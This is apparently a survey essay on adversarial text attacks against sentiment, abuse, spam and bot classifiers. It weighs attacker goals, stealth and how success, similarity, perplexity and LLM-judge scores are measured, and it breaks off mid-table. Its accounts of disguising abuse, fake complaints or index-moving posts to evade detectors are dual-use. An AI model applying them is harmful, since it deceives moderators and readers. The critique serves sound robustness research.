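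The language model made invented stories pass as true in 90.6% of attempts, but made true stories pass as invented in only 4.2%. People succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions, after the researchers removed the lowest-rated human rewrites. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model made generic changes that the classifier associates with truth, even when it was supposed to make a story seem invented.

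Direction may matter for sentiment as well. Enhos and colleagues found that the word changes that turned positive reviews negative seldom worked in reverse to turn negative reviews positive. A single success rate therefore may not show that an attack works mostly one way, which matters to a firm worried about disguised complaints rather than disguised praise.

In the experiment on true and invented stories, the judges rated whether a text was faithful to the story, not whether it looked altered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a current language model can rewrite a text without losing its meaning, but only indirect evidence that readers wouldn't notice anything suspicious.

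### Natural in one place, odd in another

Non-suspicion depends on the genuine texts that surround the altered one. "Gonna" is jarring in a sonnet but unremarkable in a tweet, where "thee" would be the odd word. Typos stand out less in posts than in news articles. In the test that Morris and colleagues propose, the same sentence could therefore pass among tweets and fail among newspaper reports.

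Researchers do not always adjust their standards for natural writing to the setting. *Breaking BERT* discusses several altered versions of a tweet that begins "I have been dying for those!!" It rejects one version because a spelling error makes it less fluent, but accepts another that replaces "dying" with "craving" and "little" with "petite". I suspect most people on Twitter would pass over the typo and wonder about "petite".

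Informal writing also makes naturalness harder to measure. Mozes and colleagues report that ratings of the unaltered film reviews varied widely, and they attribute this to the informal style. They expect formal writing, such as journalism, to be harder to alter convincingly. By the same reasoning, tweets should be easier to alter, since genuine ones are often untidy. But their short length makes convincing changes harder, because replacing one word in a twenty-word post changes 5% of the text.

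When a language model rewrites a text, its complete, polished sentences may look natural in a product review but out of place in a thread full of slang, especially to followers who know how the author usually writes. A fair test for social media would mix altered posts with genuine ones from the same community and use judges who regularly read that community's posts. Five film fans reading film reviews are closer to such judges than a general panel would be, but their ratings can't be applied to tweets.

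## The view that an attacker need not hide from readers

Someone who posts abuse wants the message to get past the filter and the victim to understand it. It doesn't matter if the victim notices the altered spelling. Chen and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers added the imperceptibility restriction and that real attackers ignore it. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the altered post only has to preserve its content.

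*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the restriction to a 2014 paper on images by Szegedy and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2019 that practical text attacks must meet it too, and would excuse visible errors only in texts used to train a more robust model. Chen and colleagues believe almost the reverse, that keeping changes small matters when the texts are training data and much less when they are used in attacks. A year after their paper, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still called imperceptibility "necessary".

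### Which goals come first

Chen and colleagues rank an attacker's goals as follows.

| Goal | Measure | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the detector | Attack success rate | First |
| Preserve the harmful meaning | Validity, as judged by people | First |
| Save computation and queries | Number of queries to the detector | First |
| Make only small changes | Edit distance | Second |
| Write well | Perplexity and grammar errors | Second |

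The number of queries ranks so high because the assumed attackers are ordinary users with no knowledge of language technology, who learn only whether a message was blocked. Such a person might try a few versions of an insult but won't try a thousand.

In tests on ten datasets, crude edits that need no expertise usually approached or beat the success rates of the most elaborate attacks, with far fewer queries. The tests used only BERT classifiers, and on some tasks no method worked well. For example, no attack got more than 6.5% of spam emails past the filter.

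The human ratings support the ranking more directly. Three annotators scored altered texts from 0 (none of the harmful meaning survives) to 2 (all of it does). On abusive posts, the crude edits averaged 1.98, while four word-substitution attacks averaged between 0.35 and 0.94, so an abuser who used the substitution attacks would often have lost the insult. One of them turned a coarse remark about a toaster into a baffling one about a "wassailer". Most of the substitution attacks normally rely on confidence scores, which the test withheld, so they may have replaced more words than usual.

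Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get more of the response the sender wants when they are fluent and look natural. Their ranking is meant for cases where the goals conflict.

### The reply: people are the audience

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reply that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing all ultimately target people, so the text must work on its readers as well as evade the detector. Hate speech fails if nobody recognises it as hateful, and a phishing email fails if its strange vocabulary makes the recipient suspicious. In one of their examples, a fake news story escaped a detector after an attack changed the names in it, so that it referred to a "Donald Hobo". They doubt that such a story could mislead anyone.

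They conclude that published success rates overstate the danger when people check the text, citing a survey in which 378 people judged most altered reviews to be the work of a computer. They make an exception for attacks on systems that do not involve or affect people, and accept that the right criteria depend on the threat.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both require an attack to preserve the text's meaning, so Chen and colleagues would also count the unrecognisable hate speech as a failure. Their concession about spam covers the phishing email. The papers still differ on whether a text that people can understand must also look untouched, and that depends on how the text affects its reader. An insult hurts once the victim understands it, even if the spelling was obviously changed to evade detection. But a scam works only if the victim believes it, and signs of tampering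 give the victim a reason to doubt it.

Human moderators give abusers little reason to make a disguised insult look more natural. A moderator who opens a reported message can read a crudely disguised insult as easily as the victim could, and the insult breaks the rules however it is disguised.

### Why sentiment analysis fits neither argument well

Chen and colleagues base their objection to sentiment analysis as a test of security on a survey of eleven earlier attack papers. All eleven tested their methods on sentiment analysis, and only three also used a security task such as detecting fake news or hate speech.

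The two kinds of task overlap. Their own collection of security tasks includes fake reviews, which people write largely to mislead shoppers about how much customers like a product. Some detectors also rely on tone, such as the fake news detector mentioned earlier and the one in *ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025), which looks for the negative emotions common in tweets about conspiracy theories.

Dyrmishi and colleagues make an argument about phishing and fake news, but their survey used only film and business reviews, which they chose because anyone can judge their sentiment. The participants had no money at stake, and nobody was trying to persuade them of anything.

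Neither paper specifies who an attacker has to fool when the target is a sentiment classifier, but that depends on what the post is for.

### A post meant to persuade readers

Suppose a company's rival spreads fake complaints about it. The rival wants the company's monitoring tool to label the complaints neutral so that nobody responds in time. But customers still have to recognize them as complaints, believe them, and think a real customer wrote them.

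Here Dyrmishi and colleagues are right that an odd phrase can ruin the attack, because it gives customers a reason to doubt the rest.

Chen and colleagues' validity score would not necessarily reveal the failure. For fake reviews, they define the harmful meaning as "inauthentic and untrue comments", and annotators judged whether that meaning had survived. A garbled fake review is still fake, so it could get full marks without persuading any shoppers. One character-level attack did average the full 2 points on this task. That score is good evidence that the edits left the content intact, but weak evidence that the reviews would have sold anything.

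### A post meant only to move an index

A trader might write posts to raise the sentiment score that an automated index gives a share. No follower has to believe the posts, or even see them. They only have to pass any automated filter and get the desired label from the classifier. This looks like the ideal case for Chen and colleagues' view, because the posts don't have to read fluently to anyone.

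But the trader hardly needs an adversarial text, because even a perfect classifier would label a plain post praising the share as positive. Altering a text becomes useful only when people must read one sentiment while the index records another, for example if a firm wants to lower a competitor's score without being seen to criticise it. The altered text then has to keep its meaning for those readers. If nobody reads the posts, preserved meaning no longer belongs in the ranking either, and the attack is closer to ordinary spam than to the attacks that most stealth research measures.

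The trader's larger difficulty is probably volume, since moving an average takes many posts and probably many accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested detectors after rewriting every bot tweet to match human habits in links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector that used only the text fell from 0.842 to 0.785. A detector that used only the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981, since nothing it measured had changed. A language model could disguise the text more thoroughly than these surface edits, but that would not affect the second detector either.

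An analyst may also read a sample of the posts later, if a score jumps for no apparent reason, and strange wording could then expose the campaign. The exception that Dyrmishi and colleagues allow therefore covers fewer indexes than one might expect. It fits an index that nobody audits, but an audit could follow once somebody loses money.

### A post altered to escape profiling

Some people try to fool classifiers without meaning harm. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, point out that the same techniques can shield people from surveillance. They reviewed the impact statements that adversarial machine learning researchers wrote for a major conference in 2020 and found that most assumed attackers are bad and defenders good. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes making protective uses a research area of their own.

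The usual opponent is a program that infers a writer's age, gender or location from ordinary posts. Sentiment is normally something the writer wants to keep. Faustini, McIver and colleagues (2024), in *IDT*, express this with two classifiers, f_p for the private attribute and f_u for the useful one. An altered text x′ succeeds if

f_p(x′) ≠ f_p(x) and f_u(x′) = f_u(x)

For example, a product review might hide its author's gender while remaining just as clearly negative. A toy example in the same paper swaps the roles, treating sentiment as the private attribute and topic as the useful one. This would suit an employee who wants to discuss a company without a monitoring program recording their opinion of it.

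A user who alters posts to avoid profiling has to fool only the profiler. The posts must make sense to friends and followers, but those readers may know that the user relies on a privacy tool. *Adversary for Social Good* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2023) still requires altered posts to be readable and free of garbled text, because the user will publish them, but it allows small misspellings.

Li and colleagues' tool changed an average of 1.4 to 5.2 words per post, depending on the task. It cut a small neural network's accuracy at guessing gender from 62.25% to 18.42% on tweets and from 69.20% to 9.66% on blogs. These figures overstate the privacy gained. The network chose between two answers, so anyone who knew about the tool could reverse its guesses and be right 90.34% of the time on blogs, more often than before the texts were altered. The protection was also less reliable against profilers the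 tool had not prepared for. When Li and colleagues tried the altered texts on other networks, between 31% and 77% still fooled them.

So it can matter whether the profiler notices the alteration, even when readers don't care. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) defines the stealth of a tool that disguises who wrote a text as how hard it is for an opponent to tell whether the tool has been used. The tools of the time did badly by that standard. Detectors built on language models identified disguised texts with an average F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would mean catching every disguised text with no false alarms. Detection was possible because the disguised texts were less smooth than ordinary writing.

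*The Case for Being Average* (2017) had already set three tests for such a tool: it should hide the author, keep the meaning and be inconspicuous. Its own method hid authors best in a competition but lagged on inconspicuousness, while a rival that did well on inconspicuousness and meaning hid authors poorly. An activist whom investigators are trying to identify may need a tool that passes all three tests. Someone avoiding targeted advertising can probably ignore inconspicuousness, because an advertiser who processes millions of accounts has little reason to investigate one.

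Large language models have made profiling harder to escape, because they can reason from what a post says as well as how it says it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people to rewrite short comments so that a language model could no longer infer a particular fact about the author. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In a sample the researchers examined closely, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making a detail vaguer worked better. One participant replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which was enough to hide the qualification.

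That edit hides which degree the author has from people as well as machines, whereas the other attacks in this field make a machine misclassify something that people can still see. The author gives up a little content in exchange for privacy.

Newer tools try to keep that loss small. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one model guesses the writer's attributes, another rewrites whatever revealed them, and the process repeats. Three rounds cut the accuracy of the guesses from 66.3% to 45.3%, and 50 human judges preferred the results to those of a commercial anonymizer. *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model to do similar work on the user's own computer while preserving as much meaning and fluency as possible. These tools keep text fluent for the reader's benefit, whereas fluency in the invented complaints was part of the deception.

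Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, object that a profiler can still guess an attribute from a reworded post, particularly when the attribute has only a few possible values. They combined rewriting with a second defence that interferes with the profiling model's answer, and cut the profiler's accuracy from about 50% to below 5%. The second defence needs access to the model's internals, so it worked only on open models.

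A profiler also rarely has to rely on one post. *GraphProfiler* (2026) links clues from across a user's whole history. It inferred attributes correctly 86.7% of the time on one benchmark and 84.6% on another. It identifies the posts behind each inference, and removing those posts lowered its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. A user could therefore get much of the protection by rewriting a few revealing posts, but would first have to find them, and some may be years old.

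## Automatic scores for success and stealth

Researchers use automatic scores to report how well an attack worked. Some measure how often the classifier changes its label, and others estimate whether a reader would accept the altered text. Attacks also use some of these scores to guide their search.

### Counting successes

Papers on text attacks usually report one or both of these:

attack success rate = (posts flipped) / (posts the classifier first read correctly)

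accuracy under attack = (posts it still reads correctly) / (all posts)

Suppose a classifier reads 900 of 1,000 posts correctly and an attack flips 540 of them. The attack success rate is 540/900, or 60%. The classifier still reads 360 posts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 36%. One score follows from the other if we know how accurate the classifier was to begin with:

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

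Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the classifier's accuracy before the attack. An accuracy of 36% could result from a poor classifier that was right only 60% of the time and an attack that succeeded on only 40% of the texts it had classified correctly.

Neither formula uses human judgments. Suppose people give 400 of the 540 flipped posts their original label, and 150 of those 400 also raise no suspicion. Validity is then 400/540, or 74%. An attacker who needs posts that read naturally succeeds with 150 of 900 posts, or 16.7%.

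The 140 flipped posts that lost their original sentiment also make the classifier look less accurate than it is. If there are only two labels and readers agree with the new one for all 140 posts, the classifier has labeled 500 of the 1,000 posts correctly, not 360.

An attack with a higher success rate can even be worse. Another program might flip 720 of the 900 posts, a success rate of 80%, but only 100 of those might keep their sentiment and look genuine, a useful rate of 11.1%.

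Getting the figure of 150 requires checking both conditions on the same posts. Suppose a paper reported only that, of the 540 flipped posts, 400 kept their sentiment and 200 raised no suspicion. The overlap could be as small as 60 posts (400 + 200 − 540) or as large as 200, so the useful rate could be anywhere from 6.7% to 22.2%.

Many papers also report the average number of queries (requests to the classifier) per attacked post. *LBA* gives two reasons to keep it low: queries cost money, and a stream of near-identical texts may expose the attacker. The second reason concerns stealth towards the classifier's operator, not the reader, and applies only if the queries go to the real target. An attacker who prepares posts on a substitute model can make any number of attempts without the target's operator seeing them. Some counts also exclude queries made before the attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues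 (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, train an attack program in advance and leave out the training queries because, they argue, these go to cheap offline models.

### How much of the text changed

The perturbation rate is the share of words that differ between the two versions. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, write it as

Pert(x, x′) = (1/L) Σ 1(wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′)

where L is the number of words and the term in the sum is 1 if the i-th word has changed and 0 if it hasn't. They use the rate explicitly to preserve stealth, by skipping candidates that change too large a share of the text. But their limit is looser when the attack has more queries left, which has nothing to do with what a reader would notice.

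The formula gives every changed word the same weight. Changing "film" to "films" counts as much as changing "silly" to "wonderful", and so does adding an invisible character to a word. The formula also compares the texts position by position, so it makes little sense for a paraphrase.

Text length also complicates comparisons, because an attack on longer texts can look stealthier by percentage while changing more words. With a budget of 50 queries per text, *LBA* changed 14.0% of the words in film reviews that averaged 20 words, or about three words per review. With a budget of 400 queries, it changed 4.2% of the words in reviews that averaged 215 words, or about nine words per review.

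The average also depends on which texts an attack flips. In the same tests, TextFooler flipped 13.7% of the short reviews with 50 queries per review, and changed 11.4% of the words in the reviews it flipped. With 150 queries, it flipped 73.2% and changed 14.9% of their words. The reviews it flipped only with more queries presumably needed more changes, so an attack that succeeds only on easy texts can look stealthy just because those texts need fewer changes. *LBA* therefore leaves attacks with much lower success rates out of its comparisons of quality.

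Edit distance, introduced earlier, counts changes to characters instead of words. A program calculates it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two texts. If one beginning is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both end in the same character, the distance is the same as it was without that character. Otherwise, the program drops the last character from one beginning, from the other or from both, takes whichever of these three gave the smallest distance, and adds 1. Edit distance is a reasonable measure of how badly somebody has misspelled a word, but a poor guide to meaning. A small edit can change it, as "winter" and "summer" showed, while a change from "sad" to "unhappy" takes six edits and keeps the sentiment.

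### Whether the meaning survived

To estimate similarity in meaning, a program called a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Identical texts get a similarity score of 1. Encoders are poor at distinguishing sentences that share nearly all their words but mean different things.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how word substitutions affect the similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a widely used model released in 2018. They took news items that TextFooler had altered and, at up to ten of the changed positions, inserted synonyms for the right sense, synonyms for the wrong sense, antonyms, or random words. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words,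 the score stayed above roughly 0.80. Attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower, which will filter out some nonsense but won't separate synonyms from antonyms.

Morris designed the antonym attack described earlier to find such failures. It also changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the two sentences still scored 0.93 for similarity.

Morris also proposes a way to compare similarity models. The method plots, for each threshold, the success rate of an ordinary attack that uses the similarity model as a filter against the success rate of an antonym attack on the similarity model. A better filter has a larger area under the curve, which is scaled to run from 0 to 1. In six tests on sentiment classifiers, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.51, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.45. Yet BERTScore had done better at telling paraphrases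 from non-paraphrases in two sets of sentence pairs with very similar wording. A similarity model that does well on a fixed test may therefore still do poorly when a program is searching for its mistakes.

Similarity scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Morris notes that a threshold of 0.8 on one model may correspond to 0.5 on another. Morris also notes that attacks using the same encoder have set thresholds as far apart as 0.5 and 0.8. Some attacks score only a window of words around each change, while others score the whole text, which usually gives a higher number.

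### Fluency, grammar and informal posts

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to each of a text's N tokens, based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. If an attack then replaces one token with another that the model considers 1,000 times less likely, and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by a factor of 1,000^(1/N), where N is the number of tokens. That doubles the perplexity of a ten-token post but raises that of a 200-token review by only 3.5%, although the new word may look just as odd in both.

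Raw perplexity figures are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In the 2026 tests above, average perplexity was about 209 for altered short reviews and 90 for altered long ones. The results table gives no figure for the unaltered reviews, so we can't tell how much of either number is due to the attack.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, handle this better. Their framework for evaluating attacks on sentiment classifiers gives each sentence s, with |s| words, the score

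A(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / (5 + 1))^0.8

The divisor adjusts for length. Xu and colleagues then subtract the original's score from the altered text's, so a result near zero means the change cost little fluency. This measure agreed well with human ratings for the three attacks they showed to people. But it failed badly on another attack, which they did not show to raters. That attack's texts scored slightly better than the originals while sharing almost no wording with them. They had first tried a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated word salad as acceptable.

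The usual grammar score is the number of errors a checker finds in the altered text minus the number it finds in the original, so it misses any errors the checker doesn't detect. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences that had passed LanguageTool, a popular open-source checker, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

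Perplexity and grammar checks suit informal posts particularly badly because they give better scores to standard English. A genuine post such as "ngl this phone slaps" may score poorly before anyone has altered it. An attack that expanded the abbreviation and replaced the slang would probably improve both scores, even though the new post might look out of place in the thread. Swapping one slang word for another could make the scores worse without any follower noticing. Unfamiliar formatting can also interfere with grammar checks. Morris and colleagues note that their short film reviews were already in lower case and split into tokens, which made some difficult for LanguageTool to analyse.

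Comparing each altered post with its original removes some of this problem, but alterations that tidy the text still get better scores. A fairer score would use a language model trained on posts from the same community and show how much genuine posts vary. The same problem affects filters that flag posts with high perplexity.

### Setting the thresholds by human judgement

In the most informative test of these scores, Morris and colleagues used human ratings to reset an attack's thresholds. They started with TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks whose creators had presented the altered texts as natural and faithful in meaning. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 texts from successful attacks and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes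 preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The researchers set the threshold at 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The wording of the question mattered, because people asked only how "similar" two sentences are tend to rate them too highly when most of the words match, much as sentence encoders do.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" or "an" before a plural. LanguageTool counted 20 of these in the originals and 294 in the altered versions, including "a grates, lanky flick".

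The researchers also ran their shuffled test of non-suspicion, described earlier, on short film reviews altered by TextFooler. Workers correctly identified reviews as altered or genuine 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the genuine ones.

Next, the researchers looked for similarity thresholds that matched human judgment. Workers rated whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and their ratings suggested a minimum word similarity of 0.9, compared with TextFooler's 0.5. The researchers then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds and chose 0.98, where judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They added a grammar checker but kept TextFooler's search method. The table shows the results with the original and stricter constraints.

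| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Workers also found it harder to spot the altered short reviews. Their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, much closer to chance.

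These results suggest that much of TextFooler's success depended on changes that people would not accept. In one published example, TextFooler flipped a review's predicted sentiment by changing "clever bits" to "clever smithereens". The stricter version got the same result with a better substitution, "clever traits".

But the strict filter also rejects good texts, so 10.6% is not the share of reviews for which an acceptable altered version exists. TextFooler flipped the predicted sentiment of another review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Many readers would probably accept that change, yet the stricter attack found no version that worked. The filter also accepts some bad texts. With an average rating just above 4, individual texts could still fall well short of the bar, and the business reviews fell slightly short even on average.

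Of the three constraints, the word-similarity threshold limited success the most. Removing it raised success on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker to only 11.6%.

Chiang and Lee found that the word vectors behind the word threshold often score another form of the same word, such as a plural or a past tense, higher than a true synonym. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes like "film" to "films", which keep the meaning but often break the grammar. A good score is not independent evidence of quality if the attack used that score as a filter. LanguageTool found no new grammatical errors in the stricter attack's texts because the search had already discarded every text in which it found one. Chiang and Lee conclude that the attack exploited LanguageTool's weakness at detecting wrong verb forms.

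### Better search or looser constraints

Loose constraints can also make a new attack look like a technical advance. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler also accepted less similar words, with a minimum similarity of 0.5 compared with GeneticAttack's 0.75. Its higher success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that it searched more effectively.

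Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running each search method under the same constraints, on short film reviews classified by BERT.

| Constraints | Search method | Attack success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | GeneticAttack's | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27 |
| Stricter | GeneticAttack's | 12.0% | 4,432 |

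GeneticAttack's search did slightly better in both comparisons, so the reported gain came from TextFooler's looser constraints. Switching search methods changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, compared with more than 80 for switching constraints. TextFooler's search still has a practical advantage because it needs far fewer queries.

Xu and colleagues also made comparisons fairer by adjusting six attacks until each had lowered the classifier's accuracy to about the same level, and only then comparing the texts. For reviews of restaurants and other businesses, they compared the attacks at accuracies of roughly 90%, 80% and 70%. They calculated fluency and word overlap only for texts that had fooled the classifier, because failed attempts that left the text unchanged would have improved the averages.

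One paper's framework has four criteria: the altered text must fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep the original sentiment. Software scores the first three. The paper argues that people must assess the fourth, because deciding whether a review is still negative takes human judgement.

Quality fell as the attacks grew stronger. Three attacks that added noise to word vectors soon produced incoherent text. TextFooler generally did best. Its texts had a similarity score of 0.887 when it cut one classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 86.5%, and 0.841 when it cut accuracy to 73.6%. People also rated the three best attacks, and Xu and colleagues conclude that all three "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment of the text.

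Xu and colleagues found that similarity scores generally agreed with people's judgements, which seems to contradict Chiang and Lee. The results probably differ because the studies compared different things. Xu and colleagues ranked attacks that varied greatly in quality, which even a rough score can do. Chiang and Lee tested whether the score could separate good replacements from bad ones in otherwise identical sentences. An attack uses the score for this harder task each time it accepts or rejects a candidate replacement.

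### What papers reported in 2026

These warnings have not changed the standard scores much. *PivotAttack* reports attack success and perturbation rate, and uses sentence similarity to choose among candidates. *RL-ATTACK* reports accuracy under attack, queries, similarity and the percentage of tokens changed, and describes a lower percentage as a "less conspicuous edit". But an edit can change few tokens and still be conspicuous. In one of the paper's own examples, the attack changed a single token by replacing the full stop after "people" with a letter, and almost anyone would notice the resulting "peopleg".

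Three of the four 2026 attack papers discussed here (*RL-ATTACK*, *LBA* and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*) measure similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. This 2018 model treated antonyms much like synonyms in Chiang and Lee's test.

The third of those papers also has the problem that Morris and colleagues identified in 2020. In the paper's best result, its GAversary attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it only to 27.6%. By the formula given earlier, their success rates were about 92% and 64%. But GAversary changed nearly twice as many words, and its texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Unlike BAE, it also sets no minimum similarity. Some of GAversary's advantage may come from a better search, but we can't tell how much until somebody runs both searches under the same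 constraints.

### Language models as judges of altered text

*LBA*, published in July 2026, adds a newer kind of score. It asks GPT-4o for the sentiment of each altered text and whether it fully understands the text, then calculates

consistency rate = (altered texts that GPT-4o gives the original label) / (all altered texts)

fully understood rate = (altered texts that GPT-4o reports fully understanding) / (all altered texts)

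The table gives the results for texts that fooled BERT on the smallest query budget.

| Reviews | Originals that GPT-4o labels correctly | Consistency rate | Fully understood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| Business reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

These were the best scores among the attacks compared, but they look much less impressive than the success rates. The attack flipped the classifier's prediction for 90.7% of the short film reviews, but by GPT-4o's judgement, at most 38% of those reviews both kept their original label and were fully understandable. At most about 34% of all the reviews therefore met all three conditions. The paper reports label preservation and understandability separately, so the share could be as low as 4%.

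Even the upper figure does not directly measure whether readers suspected tampering. The paper suggests that changes are harder to detect in a text that readers fully understand, but a reader can understand a text and still notice that it has been altered. The table also doesn't give the fully understood rate for the original texts. Short, lower-case film reviews might do poorly on this question even when unaltered.

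A more basic problem is that the judge is itself a classifier. When GPT-4o gives an altered review a new label, either the meaning has changed or the alteration has fooled GPT-4o too. The second explanation is a real possibility, since the same paper reports that direct attacks on a version of GPT-4o flipped its labels for 71.7% of the short film reviews.

To check the labels, the researchers had ten volunteers label 50 altered texts from each attack on each of two datasets. For *LBA*'s attack, the volunteers gave the original label 70.4% of the time on short film reviews and 90.6% on long ones, close to GPT-4o's 66.2% and 91.9%. This is encouraging evidence about the labels, but the volunteers and GPT-4o judged different sets of texts, because the volunteers' texts were made with a larger query budget. Nobody checked the "fully understood" answers against people's.

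An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), compared human and ChatGPT ratings of altered news headlines more directly. Three English teachers and the version of ChatGPT available at the time answered the same questions, rating fluency and preserved meaning from 1 to 5 on 100 pairs of headlines for each attack.

| Headlines | Fluency, teachers | Fluency, ChatGPT | Meaning, teachers | Meaning, ChatGPT |
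|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | – |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS, a thesaurus-based attack | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT's scores, like the teachers', were highest for BAE's altered headlines and indicated that all three attacks made headlines less fluent. But ChatGPT's scores were usually higher than the teachers', by about 0.7 points for BAE. This difference is harmless if researchers only want to rank attacks, but it can change which attacks meet a pass mark. With a pass mark of 3.5, BAE would pass on ChatGPT's scores and fail on the teachers'.

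Raters can also agree on average but disagree about individual texts. When the same study compared a related model with the teachers on short stories, both preferred human-written stories overall. For individual stories, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.12 to 0.14 for grammar and about 0.4 for relevance to the prompt, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The teachers did not agree closely with one another about grammar either, so some of the disagreement is due to the vagueness of the question. These models are now several generations old. Current ones may well do better, but anyone who wants to use them as judges still has to show that they do.

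For social media, researchers could give the test proposed earlier, which mixes altered posts with genuine ones, to both the model and regular readers of a community. They should ask about what matters for the attack, such as whether somebody has altered the post, and not just whether the post is understandable. They could then compare how closely the model agrees with each reader with how closely the readers agree with one another. Any pass mark could be set from the readers' answers, as Morris and colleagues did for similarity.

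The test should also include posts from an attack that used the judge as one of its filters. Attack programs are likely to start using the judge during their search because it costs far less than a panel. In 2023, rating 200 stories cost less than $5 with a language model and $140 with a teacher. A judge whose ratings match readers' ratings of ordinary altered posts could still approve the posts that such a search selects, as the similarity models did.

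## Whether readers notice the change and still read the same sentiment

Automatic scores estimate whether an altered post still expresses its original sentiment and whether anything about it looks wrong, but only human readers can settle either question. The first large experiment with readers suggested that altered posts usually kept their sentiment and raised little suspicion. Attacks did much worse in later experiments, though some of the difference comes from which texts the researchers chose and how they asked their questions.

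### The TextBugger experiment

The 2018 paper TextBugger introduced an attack that mostly misspells words but sometimes replaces them, and reported a study of 297 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants read 500 unaltered and 500 altered texts, all film reviews or Wikipedia comments. They labelled each review positive or negative and each comment toxic or non-toxic, and marked any words that looked wrong.

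Readers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones, and found only 30.1% of the errors that the attack had inserted. They weren't much better at finding the writers' own mistakes, marking 38.0% of them. These mistakes made up about a third of all the errors in the texts.

This is good evidence that people can still read the sentiment of a text with misspellings. Readers can recognise a misspelt "terrible", and a long film review usually makes its opinion clear more than once. The evidence about replaced words is weaker. Participants found them the hardest changes to spot, but TextBugger used few of them, and replacing a word can reverse the sentiment. Participants also never had to decide whether a computer had altered the text.

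### Nine word-level attacks and 378 readers

In their 2023 survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues put this question to 378 adults, who judged the output of nine word-level attacks on small classifiers of film and business reviews. No text was longer than 50 words. Among the papers that had introduced well-known attacks, three had not tested the altered texts on people, and most of the others had used twenty people or fewer.

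Participants were first told that a computer-altered text was one in which a program had replaced some words. Each then read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five unaltered, and never saw two versions of the same text. For each text, they chose a sentiment, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was from 1 to 4, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who suspected a computer also picked out the words they thought it had changed. In a later part, participants were told how many words had changed in each of four new texts and had to select exactly that many.

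The table lists the attacks from least to most suspicious. FGA and IGA are related to GeneticAttack. Like BAE and BERT-Attack, CLARE takes its replacements from a language model. PSO and Kuleshov search for replacements in two other ways.

| Texts | Validity | Suspiciousness | Changed words found, number known | Clarity (1–4) |
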